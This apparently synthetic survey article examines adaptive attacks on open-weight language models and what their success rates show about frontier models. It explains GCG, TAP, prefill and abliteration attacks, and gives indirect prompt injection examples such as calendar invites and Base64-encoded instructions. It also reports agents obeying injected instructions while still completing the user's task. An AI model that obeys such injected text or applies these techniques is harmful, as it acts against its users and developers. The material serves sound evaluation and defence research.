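# Adaptive attacks on open-weight language models, and what their results show about frontier models

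## Attacks on language models and how their success is counted

A language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, is given the tokens so far. Developers train their chat models to follow instructions but refuse some of them. An attack is an input meant to make a model act against the wishes of its developer or its user. People write some attacks by hand and find others by computer search. Researchers use attacks to find out how vulnerable a model is and to test defences, such as extra training, warnings in the prompt or filters on inputs and outputs. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that count as successful.

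Much of this testing takes place on open-weight models, which anyone can run and whose parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download and alter. Developers usually offer frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, only through their own services. How much a result on an open-weight model shows about a frontier model depends on how the attack works, what access it needs and how the researchers count its successes.

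### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer trains a model to tutor pupils by explaining methods but never giving finished answers. A pupil asks it to play a teacher marking a classmate's work, and in that role the model writes out the whole solution. The pupil is the attacker and the model is the target.

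In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party rather than the user. The targets are AI agents, which are language models with access to tools such as an email account or a web browser. Suppose a user asks her agent how many appointments she has on Friday. A stranger has sent her a calendar invitation whose description tells any assistant that reads it to email him a greeting. The agent opens the calendar, reads the description and sends the email. The user is the victim, and the attacker never accesses her account himself. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and traced the weakness to applications that blur the line between data and instructions. The software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tools' output into one long sequence of tokens, and only special marker tokens show where each part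 begins (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*).

The two attacks also differ in what counts as success. A jailbreak usually aims to make the model produce a piece of text, while an injection against an agent aims to make it take an action, which requires calling the right tool with the right arguments, sometimes over several steps.

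### Access, and the appeal of open-weight models

White-box access means the attacker can see a model's parameters and internal states and can compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change if the input changed slightly. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds a level in between, where the attacker also sees the model's probability scores for the possible tokens. In a direct attack, the attacker develops the attack on the target model itself. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops it on a different model, the surrogate, and then tries it on the target. An attacker can therefore use white-box access to a surrogate to try to attack a target without having white-box access to that target.

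The first reason researchers favour open-weight models is that everyone has white-box access to them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor with the weights and gradients can mount stronger attacks than one who can only send queries.

Attacking a commercial model can also be expensive, because automated attacks query the target many times and the service charges for each query. Nasr and colleagues report that one standard configuration uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a single string of 20 tokens. A downloaded model has no such fees, although *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the necessary graphics processors may be out of reach for many academic groups.

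Experiments on downloaded models are also easier to repeat. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) describe how commercial services change without notice and companies retire old versions, after which nobody can repeat the experiments done on them. A service may also add hidden instructions and filters to its model, so when an attack fails, an outsider cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. A downloaded version stays fixed and runs without these additions. Michaelov and colleagues still advise researchers to record the hardware and software they used, because these can also change a model's behaviour.

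Attacks on open-weight models are also easier to publish. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that leading companies' terms of service prohibited most independent research into sensitive flaws, that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, and that researchers were unsure whether they could release the attacks they had found. No company can suspend researchers' access to a model on their own machines, and readers can download the same version to check a published attack.

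Open-weight models are convenient to experiment on, but even advanced ones trail the frontier by several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and those used in attack experiments are often far smaller than the best open-weight models. Hofer and colleagues, for example, ran their white-box attacks on two models of about four billion parameters, which were small enough to let them run many attacks in parallel.

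### How GCG and TAP search

Two automated attacks recur throughout this literature. The first, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), needs white-box access. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, devised it for jailbreaks. The attacker leaves the forbidden request as it is and appends a string of extra tokens, which the program then improves bit by bit. To improve anything, the program needs a number to push down. Zou and colleagues chose an opening for the reply, one in which the model agrees to the request, and defined the loss as

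loss = −log P(chosen opening | prompt).

The model is more likely to begin by agreeing when the loss is lower. The attacker hopes that a model that begins this way will go on to do what the user asked.

Trying every token in the vocabulary at every position would take far too long, so at each step the program uses the gradient to estimate which swaps would lower the loss most, and keeps a shortlist for each position. It draws a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and adopts the best one. It then repeats the process from the new string. The final string is usually gibberish to a human reader.

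Hofer and colleagues adapted this to injections. They kept the attacker's instruction fixed and placed 15 adjustable tokens before it and 15 after. The target reply was a sentence in which the agent confirms that it will carry out the instruction. Each run took 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, or about 205,000 candidate strings.

Tree of attacks with pruning (TAP) works through language alone and needs only black-box access. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes a setup with two models besides the target, an attacker that writes prompts and an evaluator that grades them. In each round, the attacker is given the record of earlier attempts and writes several variations of the current prompts. The evaluator discards those that look unlikely to work, the rest go to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies. If a reply amounts to a jailbreak, the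 search ends. Otherwise, the highest-scoring prompts go into the next round. Unlike PAIR, an older method that follows a single line of revisions, TAP follows several at once.

TAP's prompts read as ordinary language, and its search is much smaller than GCG's. The version by Hofer and colleagues begins from three starting points, makes three variations of each surviving candidate, keeps at most eight, and goes at most five levels deep, so it examines at most around a hundred candidates. Both methods guide the search with a proxy for success. GCG uses the probability of an opening sentence and TAP uses a grade from another model, and either can be high even when the attack fails.

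### What makes an attack adaptive

A static attack comes from a fixed list, and the evaluator uses it unchanged against every defence. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works. If the defenders change the defence, the attacker must be allowed to adapt again.

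A filter that rejects any prompt containing unreadable text would appear strong when tested against standard GCG, because it would block the unreadable prompts that GCG produces. An attacker who knew about the filter would search for readable prompts instead, perhaps with TAP, so the filter's apparent strength would be due to the choice of attack.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend that evaluators assume the attacker knows how the defence works, even though real attackers may not know. This follows a rule in security engineering called Kerckhoffs' principle, which says that a system should keep secret only something small and easy to replace, like a password. They also explain that running well-known attacks with default settings is not enough, because the inventors of those attacks tuned them against earlier defences, and they may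 work badly or not at all against a new one. Nasr and colleagues apply the same standard to language models, so they do not count a generic run of GCG or TAP on a small budget as adaptive, even though it optimises against the target. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) go further and argue that adapting an attack cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis.

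The demand is strict because calling a defence robust means claiming that no attack within the stated limits works against it, and many published defences later failed against attacks their designers had not tried. A measured ASR is therefore only a lower bound on the success rate the best attacker could achieve.

### AgentDojo

Testing injections requires an agent that has a task and access to something an attack could harm. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used environment for such tests. It simulates a bank, a travel agency, the messaging service Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage. Each of these four settings has a state (the full record of its messages, files or transactions at a given moment) and tools the agent uses to read or change that state.

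A user task is an ordinary request, such as counting the appointments on a certain day. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending a particular link to a colleague. The data contain placeholders where an outsider could plausibly have written something, such as an email body, and the attack under test fills them with text. Every user task comes with a known sequence of correct tool calls, so the designers can put placeholders where a competent agent will look.

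The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gave 629 security cases, and the collection has since grown to more than 900. When the agent finishes, a short program checks the final state to see whether, say, the email went to the attacker's address. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too. AgentDojo can also give the agent an injection task openly, as if the user had asked for it, to test whether the agent can do it at all.

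### Counting successes

On AgentDojo, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The definition is looser in jailbreak research. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an ASR normally counts goals met, where a goal is one forbidden request, but that studies allow different numbers of tries per goal. In one published comparison they examine, one attack got 392 replies to each request and effectively needed only one to succeed, while the other attack got one reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, 392 replies give at least one success 98% of the time.

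Success@N makes the number of tries explicit: it is the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If each try on a case succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

An attack that works 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. This is the rate that matters for an attacker who can easily try again. Evaluators who make only 20 tries should note that there is about a 36% chance that all of them fail.

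However, tries on one test case are often not independent. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time, but repeated runs of a prompt share its strengths and weaknesses. Hofer and colleagues ran four separate searches per case and tested each resulting injection six times. That makes 24 tries per case, but the results of the six tries with the same injection are partly dependent on one another. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) handles this by counting the varied prompts separately from the replies to each.

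A hypothetical example shows how much the division of tries between prompts and replies matters. Suppose one prompt in ten works half the time and the other nine never work, so a single try succeeds 5% of the time on average. Twenty different prompts with one reply each give a 64% chance of at least one success. Four prompts with five replies each give about 33%. One prompt with twenty replies gives about 10%, because the replies can succeed only if that prompt is one that works.

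Differences between test cases have a similar effect. If an attack succeeds 10% of the time on half the cases and never on the other half, the average is again 5%, but Success@20 is 44% even when the tries on each case are independent. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show that the chance of failing on any one case shrinks exponentially with more tries, while the average over many cases can fall much more slowly because tries on a few very hard cases almost never succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the spread of difficulty with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over probabilities between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of unbroken cases then falls in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means many cases have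 a success chance close to zero. An evaluator who puts an average ASR into the simple formula will therefore tend to overstate Success@N.

Where a person or a model judges the replies, the judge's mistakes enter the figure as well. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR for single tries as

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a),

where a is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. With an attack that never works, a judge that passes 3% of failures still produces an ASR of 3%. A judge that misses most real successes can push a substantial rate down towards zero.

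The last measure, baseline utility, is the share of ordinary tasks a model completes when nobody is attacking it. It should be reported with any ASR for an agent, because carrying out an injected task takes much the same skill as completing the user's own task.

A near-zero ASR against a defended open-weight agent can have several causes. The defence may have stopped attacks that would otherwise have worked. The search may have been too short, or the attacker model too weak at writing injections, to find one that would get through. The agent may have followed the injected instruction but botched the tool call, or never opened the file that contained the instruction. These causes have different implications for a frontier model behind the same defence. If the agent only botched the tool call, a more capable model may well complete it.

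## In what ways an open-weight model is a weaker target

An open-weight model can be a weaker target than a frontier model in three ways. It may be less capable and so make more mistakes at any task. It may have had less training in refusing harmful requests and ignoring injected instructions. It may also be more exposed, since anyone who runs it can compute its gradients, write the beginning of its replies, train it further (fine-tuning) or edit its parameters. Less of this safety training and greater exposure both raise the attack success rate (ASR). Low capability can lower it, because an attack counts as a failure if the model attempts the attacker's task but gets it wrong. An open-weight model's ASR can therefore overestimate or underestimate a frontier model's.

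### Capability and training to resist

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models coped with indirect prompt injection. Seven were open-weight and twelve were closed, meaning that their developers offer them only through a service. Each model worked as an agent at a command line on 40 software tasks, such as fixing a bug or migrating a database. The researchers planted 56 hand-written injections in the files, settings and program output that the agents would read. One injection asked the agent to open a project folder to every user of the computer. They ran each suitable pairing of task and injection once with each model, which gave 26,220 runs without a defence. For every run, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions, and a program looked for concrete traces such as an altered file.

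The attack success rate, as scored by the judge, averages 20.2% across the open-weight models and 19.2% across the closed ones. The rate varies widely within both groups. The judge also scored baseline utility.

| Model | Weights | Baseline utility | ASR (judge) | ASR (program) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | open | 17.5% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | open | 65.0% | 10.4% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | open | 67.5% | 25.7% | 18.4% |
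| Gemma-3-27B | open | 72.5% | 13.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5-Nano | closed | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | closed | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | closed | 92.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |

Nguyen and colleagues also plotted the judge's ASR against scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was −0.28, which means differences in MMLU-Pro score account for about 8% of the variation in ASR. With only 16 models in the plot, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.68 to 0.25, so capability might protect models fairly well or not at all. The plot leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the most capable models in the test, but includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, a capable model with the lowest ASR of all, 3.2%. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a spending limit cut Sonnet's runs short, so including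 it makes capability look more protective than the evidence warrants.

The two scoring methods can also rank two models in opposite orders. Llama-3.2-3B is far more vulnerable than GPT-5.4 by the judge's scores, but slightly less vulnerable by the program's. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the runs on which the scores disagreed. In runs that only the judge scored as compromised, the agent had usually adopted the attacker's goal without achieving it, as one would expect of a model that completes 17.5% of its ordinary tasks. GPT-5.4's true rate is harder to determine, because the program sometimes counted ordinary work as a trace of the attack, while the judge missed 40% of the compromises that human annotators found in a sample weighted towards disputed runs.

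One experiment in *INFUSE* separates the effect of training from the effect of capability. Meta-SecAlign is a pair of Llama models with extra training against prompt injection, and Nguyen and colleagues tested each on the same 400 cases as the ordinary Llama model it came from. With the extra training, the ASR fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the one with 70 billion. The small model with this training is a much harder target than the large model without it. Similarly, Chouldechova and colleagues mention that Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open-weight model, was one of the safest of the eight models in a large comparison of jailbreaks.

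### Exposure and prefill attacks

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first tokens of the reply himself and lets the model continue, so the model draws its next token from

P(next token | request, attacker's opening).

Safety training mostly teaches a model to begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal. If the reply instead begins by agreeing, the model is unlikely to refuse afterwards. GCG searches for hundreds of steps for a prompt that makes such an opening likely. An attacker who can prefill the reply types the opening directly, which requires no gradients and little computing power.

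In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) ran the largest test of the method, on 50 open-weight models. They used 179 plainly harmful requests and prepared 115 openings for each, with five versions each of 23 kinds. A reply counted as a success only if two judge models both rated it as giving real help. For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times with no opening.

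Against most of six large recent models, the best single kind of opening succeeded on 74% to over 90% of requests, counting a request as a success if any of its five versions worked. When success with any of the 115 openings counted, the success rate was close to 100%. The exception was the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, with rates of about 32% and 75%.

These results separate exposure from the other two weaknesses. Kimi-K2-Thinking was one of the two model families that refused most often without prefilling, yet the most effective kind of prefilled opening succeeded on over 90% of requests. Its refusal training worked only when the model wrote its own first words. DeepSeek-R1, a capable model with 671 billion parameters, had much weaker refusal training and gave a harmful reply to 83% of the requests at least once in 115 attempts without prefilling. Within most model families, larger and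 smaller versions were about equally vulnerable to prefilling.

Prefilling can also make a model less capable. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, writes out its reasoning before it answers. When Struppek and colleagues put the opening at the start of the reasoning, the model usually went on to identify the request as forbidden, and the ASR over all openings was 25%. When they left the reasoning empty and began the answer instead, the ASR rose to at least 99%. But skipping the reasoning lowered the model's score on a mathematics test, normally 96.2%, by between 10 and 54 percentage points. An opening that imitated the model's own safety reasoning succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points.

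Attackers who have a model's parameters can also edit out its tendency to refuse, a technique called abliteration. Struppek and colleagues tested abliterated versions of three models and found ASRs from 78.2% to 98.3% without prefilling. Some developers have tried to build open-weight models whose safeguards survive fine-tuning. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that abliteration and prefilling raised the ASR against such models from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

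Closed models can also be exposed to prefill attacks if the service allows prefilling. Anthropic's developer page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to control the format of Claude's replies. Do, a developer at TrendAI Research, reports that Anthropic removed the feature with Claude 4.6 and that OpenAI's own service blocks it, while the usual programs for running open-weight models accept it by default. In Do's tests, the attack worked at least occasionally on every model that accepted a prefill, including closed ones.

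### Open and closed models side by side

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, found a much wider gap between open-weight and closed models than Nguyen and colleagues did. They asked five models to turn industrial documents, such as safety sheets and shipping manifests, into structured records. An injection, either in the document or at the end of the prompt, told the model to do something else, such as change a value or leave out a field. Over 3,000 trials, the ASR was 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 83.8% for Mistral-7B, all open-weight. It was 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. (Watson and colleagues give the last model's name as Claude 4.6 Sonnet when they describe the setup.)

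The three open-weight models have only seven or eight billion parameters, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of open weights from that of size or training. Claude was also more vulnerable to some injections than its average suggests. It almost never obeyed an injection that openly told it to ignore its instructions, but it wrote false information into the record in 45% of the trials where the injection asked it to. GPT-4o did so in all of them. Watson and colleagues suggest that these injections succeed because a request to correct a figure looks like ordinary work.

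They detected successful attacks by searching the output for telltale text and did not check whether the records were otherwise correct, so there is no baseline utility to compare with the attack success rates. In one case, Claude noticed the attack and warned that a document contained a suspicious confidential section, but leaked the secret reference number by repeating it in the warning.

Llama-3.1-8B appears in both experiments, with an ASR of 85.5% here and 22.0% in *INFUSE*. Part of the difference is probably due to what the attacker asks for, since putting a false value into a record takes one sentence of output, while many of the *INFUSE* injections need a working command. The 63.5-point difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and Claude in Watson's experiment, so an ASR is of little use for judging a model without a description of the task.

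Jailbreaks show a similar spread. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco, a networking company that sells security products for AI. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts picked at random from a private collection. They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, pursue 96 harmful goals in conversations with the targets. It used five strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation, adjusted its messages to the replies, and judged whether each attack had worked.

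Single prompts succeeded 13.11% of the time on average, and conversations 64.21%. The success rate for conversations ranged from 25.86% for Google's Gemma-3-1B, which has one billion parameters, to 92.78% for Mistral Large-2. Chang and colleagues suggest that Google's emphasis on safety training explains Gemma's low rate. However, single prompts succeeded against Gemma 15.33% of the time, above the average and more than twice the rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. Such a small model may also lose track of a long conversation, or write replies too poor to count as harmful.

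Cisco then ran a similar test on 15 closed models. The conversational ASR was between 11.16% and 16.20% for Anthropic's Claude models, 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. The lowest was 7.89%, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and the highest was 88.30%, for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. These figures overlap with most of the open-weight range. Single-prompt attacks, however, succeeded 34.05% of the time against Nova 2 Lite and about 2% to 4% of the time against the Claude models, so the ranking of the closed models depends on the attack.

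### When more capable models are more vulnerable

A capable model can carry out harmful tasks that a weaker one would fail at. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave AI agents control of a robot arm, mostly in simulation, and set them 36 tasks with a dangerous or forbidden outcome. They ran GPT-6 Astra at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The attack success rate was 72.22% at low effort, 75.00% at medium and 94.29% at high. The model never refused, and every task that ended safely was a failed attempt, so the higher success rate came from better execution.

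The experiment is small, and the rise from medium to high effort amounts to about six tasks. Nearly half of the tasks had no attacker, only a user who innocently asked for something unsafe, such as wiping an electronic part with a cloth that turned out to be wet. On openly malicious requests the ASR rose from 50% to 100%, but there were no more than eight of these tasks. On indirect injections it showed no upward trend, at 90.91%, 81.82% and 90.91% for low, medium and high effort. The agent could already carry out most of the injection tasks at low effort, so the ASR had little room to rise.

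Reasoning had the opposite effect on Grok 4.1 Fast. When Cisco switched it on, the conversational ASR fell from 88.30% to 43.47%. A plausible explanation is that reasoning makes a model better at whatever it already tends to do. If the model has learned to refuse a kind of request, reasoning gives it more chance to recognise one. The robot agent showed no tendency to refuse, so reasoning only made it better at the task.

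GPT-5's results in *INFUSE* fit this account. Its ASR was 26.3%, against 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often mistook an injected instruction for a requirement of the job and carried it out alongside the user's request. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

An attacker can also write an instruction in a code such as Base64, which represents text as strings of letters and digits. Only a model that can read the code can obey the instruction, so a more capable model may be more vulnerable. A filter that checks only the surface of the text may let the instruction through regardless of the model's ability to decode it. *AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) reports that disguised instructions of this sort passed the strictest of three simulated filters 76% of the time, more than any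 of the nine other types of injection. This is weak evidence about models, because Wang counted an attack as successful once it passed the filter, whether or not a model then followed it.

### Whether the rates can be compared

All of this evidence relies on comparing ASRs. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another would fail this condition, however accurate the figures. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately estimates its own quantity.

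To make the first condition precise, they define a threat model with three parts,

M = (s, D, C).

Here s is the true criterion of success, which gives 1 if a reply to a request is harmful in the intended sense and 0 if it is not. D is the distribution of goals that the attackers might pursue. C stands for the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge and whether he uses a direct or a transfer attack. The evaluator must also decide how to combine several tries at one goal. With one try per goal, the quantity of interest is

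α = P(s = 1 for the reply),

where the probability covers both the choice of goal from D and the randomness of the model. With N tries it is the probability that at least one reply succeeds, which Success@N estimates. An experiment can only estimate these quantities, because it uses a fallible judge in place of s and a limited list of requests in place of D.

An attack can look effective just because it gets many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat the requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had scored 88% with about as many tries, though with a different judge.

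Cisco's two tests show why these conditions are needed. They gave a conversational ASR of 25.86% for Gemma-3-1B and 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Comparing those figures directly would make it seem that a tiny open-weight model resists persistent attackers about as well as one of OpenAI's flagship models.

The first difficulty is how to count tries in a conversation. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) distinguishes two methods. The standard one judges only the last reply and counts the conversation as a single try. The other counts a success if any reply is harmful, so its ASR for the same conversations is always equal or higher. Chang and colleagues assessed whether each conversation achieved its goal. Cisco describes the later data as 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or nearly five attacks per conversation. If the later percentages are shares of attacks, one success in a conversation of five attacks contributes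 20%, compared with 100% under Chang and colleagues' earlier method.

Limits on conversation length also matter, because some models take more turns to break. *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026) reports that one attack on models that can read images took an average of three to four turns against small open-weight models and five to eight against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A short limit would therefore favour Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

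The same problem affects the contrast between single prompts and conversations. The conversations in the open-weight test averaged five to ten turns. If each turn were an independent try with a 13.11% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 50% after five turns and 75% after ten. Chang and colleagues measured an ASR of 64.21%, which lies between the two. Some of the apparent advantage of conversations may therefore come from having more tries. The strategies may still have helped, because real turns are not independent and the formula tends to overstate the effect of repetition.

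A model's attack success rate also depends on its settings. Changing Grok's reasoning setting shifted its rate by 45 points, far more than the gap between Gemma and GPT-5.4, so a rate measured in one configuration may not hold for the same model in another.

The conversations were direct attacks in both tests, since the attacker responded to the target's own replies. The single prompts were static and came from a collection that predated the tests. If someone had refined them on particular models, they would work like transfer attacks against all other models, and any target that resembled those particular models would look weaker.

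The measured attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the open-weight models, but Cisco's account of the later test does not name a judge. Even a single judge can make different errors on two targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks on each of two systems truly succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. If it recognises 90% of the successes against one system but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, the expected ASR is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% for the other system, its expected ASR is 46%. In one real case, Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of replying safely that two judges often mistook for harm.

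The requests must also represent the harm the evaluator cares about. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten supposedly forbidden political requests in one published collection clearly broke OpenAI's policy. In Cisco's later test, profanity, specialised advice and hate speech were among the kinds of content that single prompts elicited most often. Two models with the same overall ASR could therefore differ greatly in how much serious harm they allow.

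The nearly equal scores of Gemma-3-1B and GPT-5.4 therefore show very little. Comparisons within each test are more reliable because the models faced the same attacks, and a gap as wide as the one between Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude models is unlikely to result from scoring errors alone. But using the same attacks doesn't explain why a model scored low. To find out why so few conversations succeeded against Gemma, someone would have to read them and separate the replies in which it refused from those in which it tried to comply and failed.

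## Attacks that fail because the model cannot carry them out

The attack success rate (ASR) gives the same score to a model that refuses an attack and to a model that tries to obey and fails. For an injection to work, the agent must take up the injected instruction, at which point the injection has hijacked it, and must then complete the attacker's task. So

P(success) = P(hijacked) × P(completes the attacker's task, given hijacked).

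P(hijacked) depends on how well the agent resists. The other factor depends on how good the agent is at its work.

Suppose injections hijack a weak agent 80% of the time, but once hijacked it completes the attacker's task only 20% of the time. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. Injections hijack a stronger agent only 20% of the time, but it then completes the task 90% of the time, so its ASR is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. Judged by ASR alone, the two agents seem about equally secure. If the weak agent became as capable as the strong one but no more resistant to injections, its ASR would rise to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

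In the first tests on AgentDojo, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found this unsurprising, because models with low baseline utility often fail at the attacker's goal even when the injection succeeds. The injection tasks take between one and twenty steps, and long tasks magnify small differences in skill. If an agent gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, it completes a task of k steps with probability q^k. An agent with q = 0.9 would complete a twenty-step task 12% of the time, while one with q = 0.98 would complete it 67% of the time.

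Capable models also fail to carry out some attacks. One AgentDojo injection told the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both, and AgentDojo scored those runs as failed attacks.

### Hijacking and completion in WASP

Evtimov and colleagues (2025) measured hijacking and completion separately in *WASP*, a benchmark for agents that browse the web. They ran copies of the software site GitLab and the forum Reddit, and the attacker could write only what an ordinary user could, such as a post or a bug report. The 21 attacker goals included deleting the user's project and changing the email address on the user's account. Combining each goal with two easy user tasks and two styles of injection gave 84 cases.

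The intermediate attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the attack diverted the agent from the user's task. GPT-4o judged this from the agent's reasoning and actions. The end-to-end ASR is the share of cases in which the agent achieved the attacker's goal, which a program checked at the end. Dividing the end-to-end rate by the intermediate rate gives the share of diverted agents that achieved the attacker's goal.

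| Agent | Intermediate ASR | End-to-end ASR | Completed, given hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (tool calls) | 53.6% | 0.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (text and screenshots) | 42.9% | 3.6% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 58.3% | 6.0% | 10% |
| o1 (tools described in developer message) | 58.3% | 15.5% | 27% |
| o1 (tools described in system message) | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |

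Across all the agents Evtimov and colleagues tested, including some with a warning in the prompt, the intermediate attack success rate ranged from 17% to 86% and the end-to-end rate from 0% to 17%. The researchers call this "security by incompetence".

Claude Sonnet 3.5 and one of the o1 agents had the same intermediate ASR, 58.3%, yet o1 achieved the attacker's goal more than twice as often. o1 was also better at ordinary work, completing 21% of a harder set of web tasks without any attack, while Claude completed 2%. Much of this gap probably came from the software around the models. Claude operated a whole desktop from screenshots, which included opening the browser and logging in, while o1 received each page as text and had ready-made browser commands. Carrying out an attack therefore depends on the ability of the whole agent, and the same model may carry out more attacks with better tools.

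Evtimov and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's actions by hand to see where the attacks failed. In nearly half of the attacks they examined, its first action served the attacker. It then sometimes returned to the user's task, but often it clicked on unrelated parts of the page while its reasoning showed it was still trying to do what the attacker wanted.

### Low success rates from agents that can do little

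Most evaluations report only whether the attacker's goal was achieved, which makes it harder to tell when an attack failed because the model could not carry it out. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on copies of websites such as Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. It combined each of 18 ordinary tasks with 35 injections, for 630 cases per model. Every injection was meant to persuade the agent to click a button or link to the attacker's site, and the click alone counted as a success.

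| Model | Baseline utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, had the second-lowest ASR of the six models, but it completed only 4 of the 18 ordinary tasks. Korgul and colleagues take the results for GPT-5 and Claude as a sign that models that stick to their task are harder to exploit. That cannot explain Maverick's low ASR, because it rarely finishes its task. Most of the injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on Maverick, which is another reason to doubt that it resists them. Its low ASR may come partly from runs in which it never reached the injection or got stuck. In 639 of the 3,780 runs across all six models, the agent read an injection and then used up its 35 permitted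 steps.

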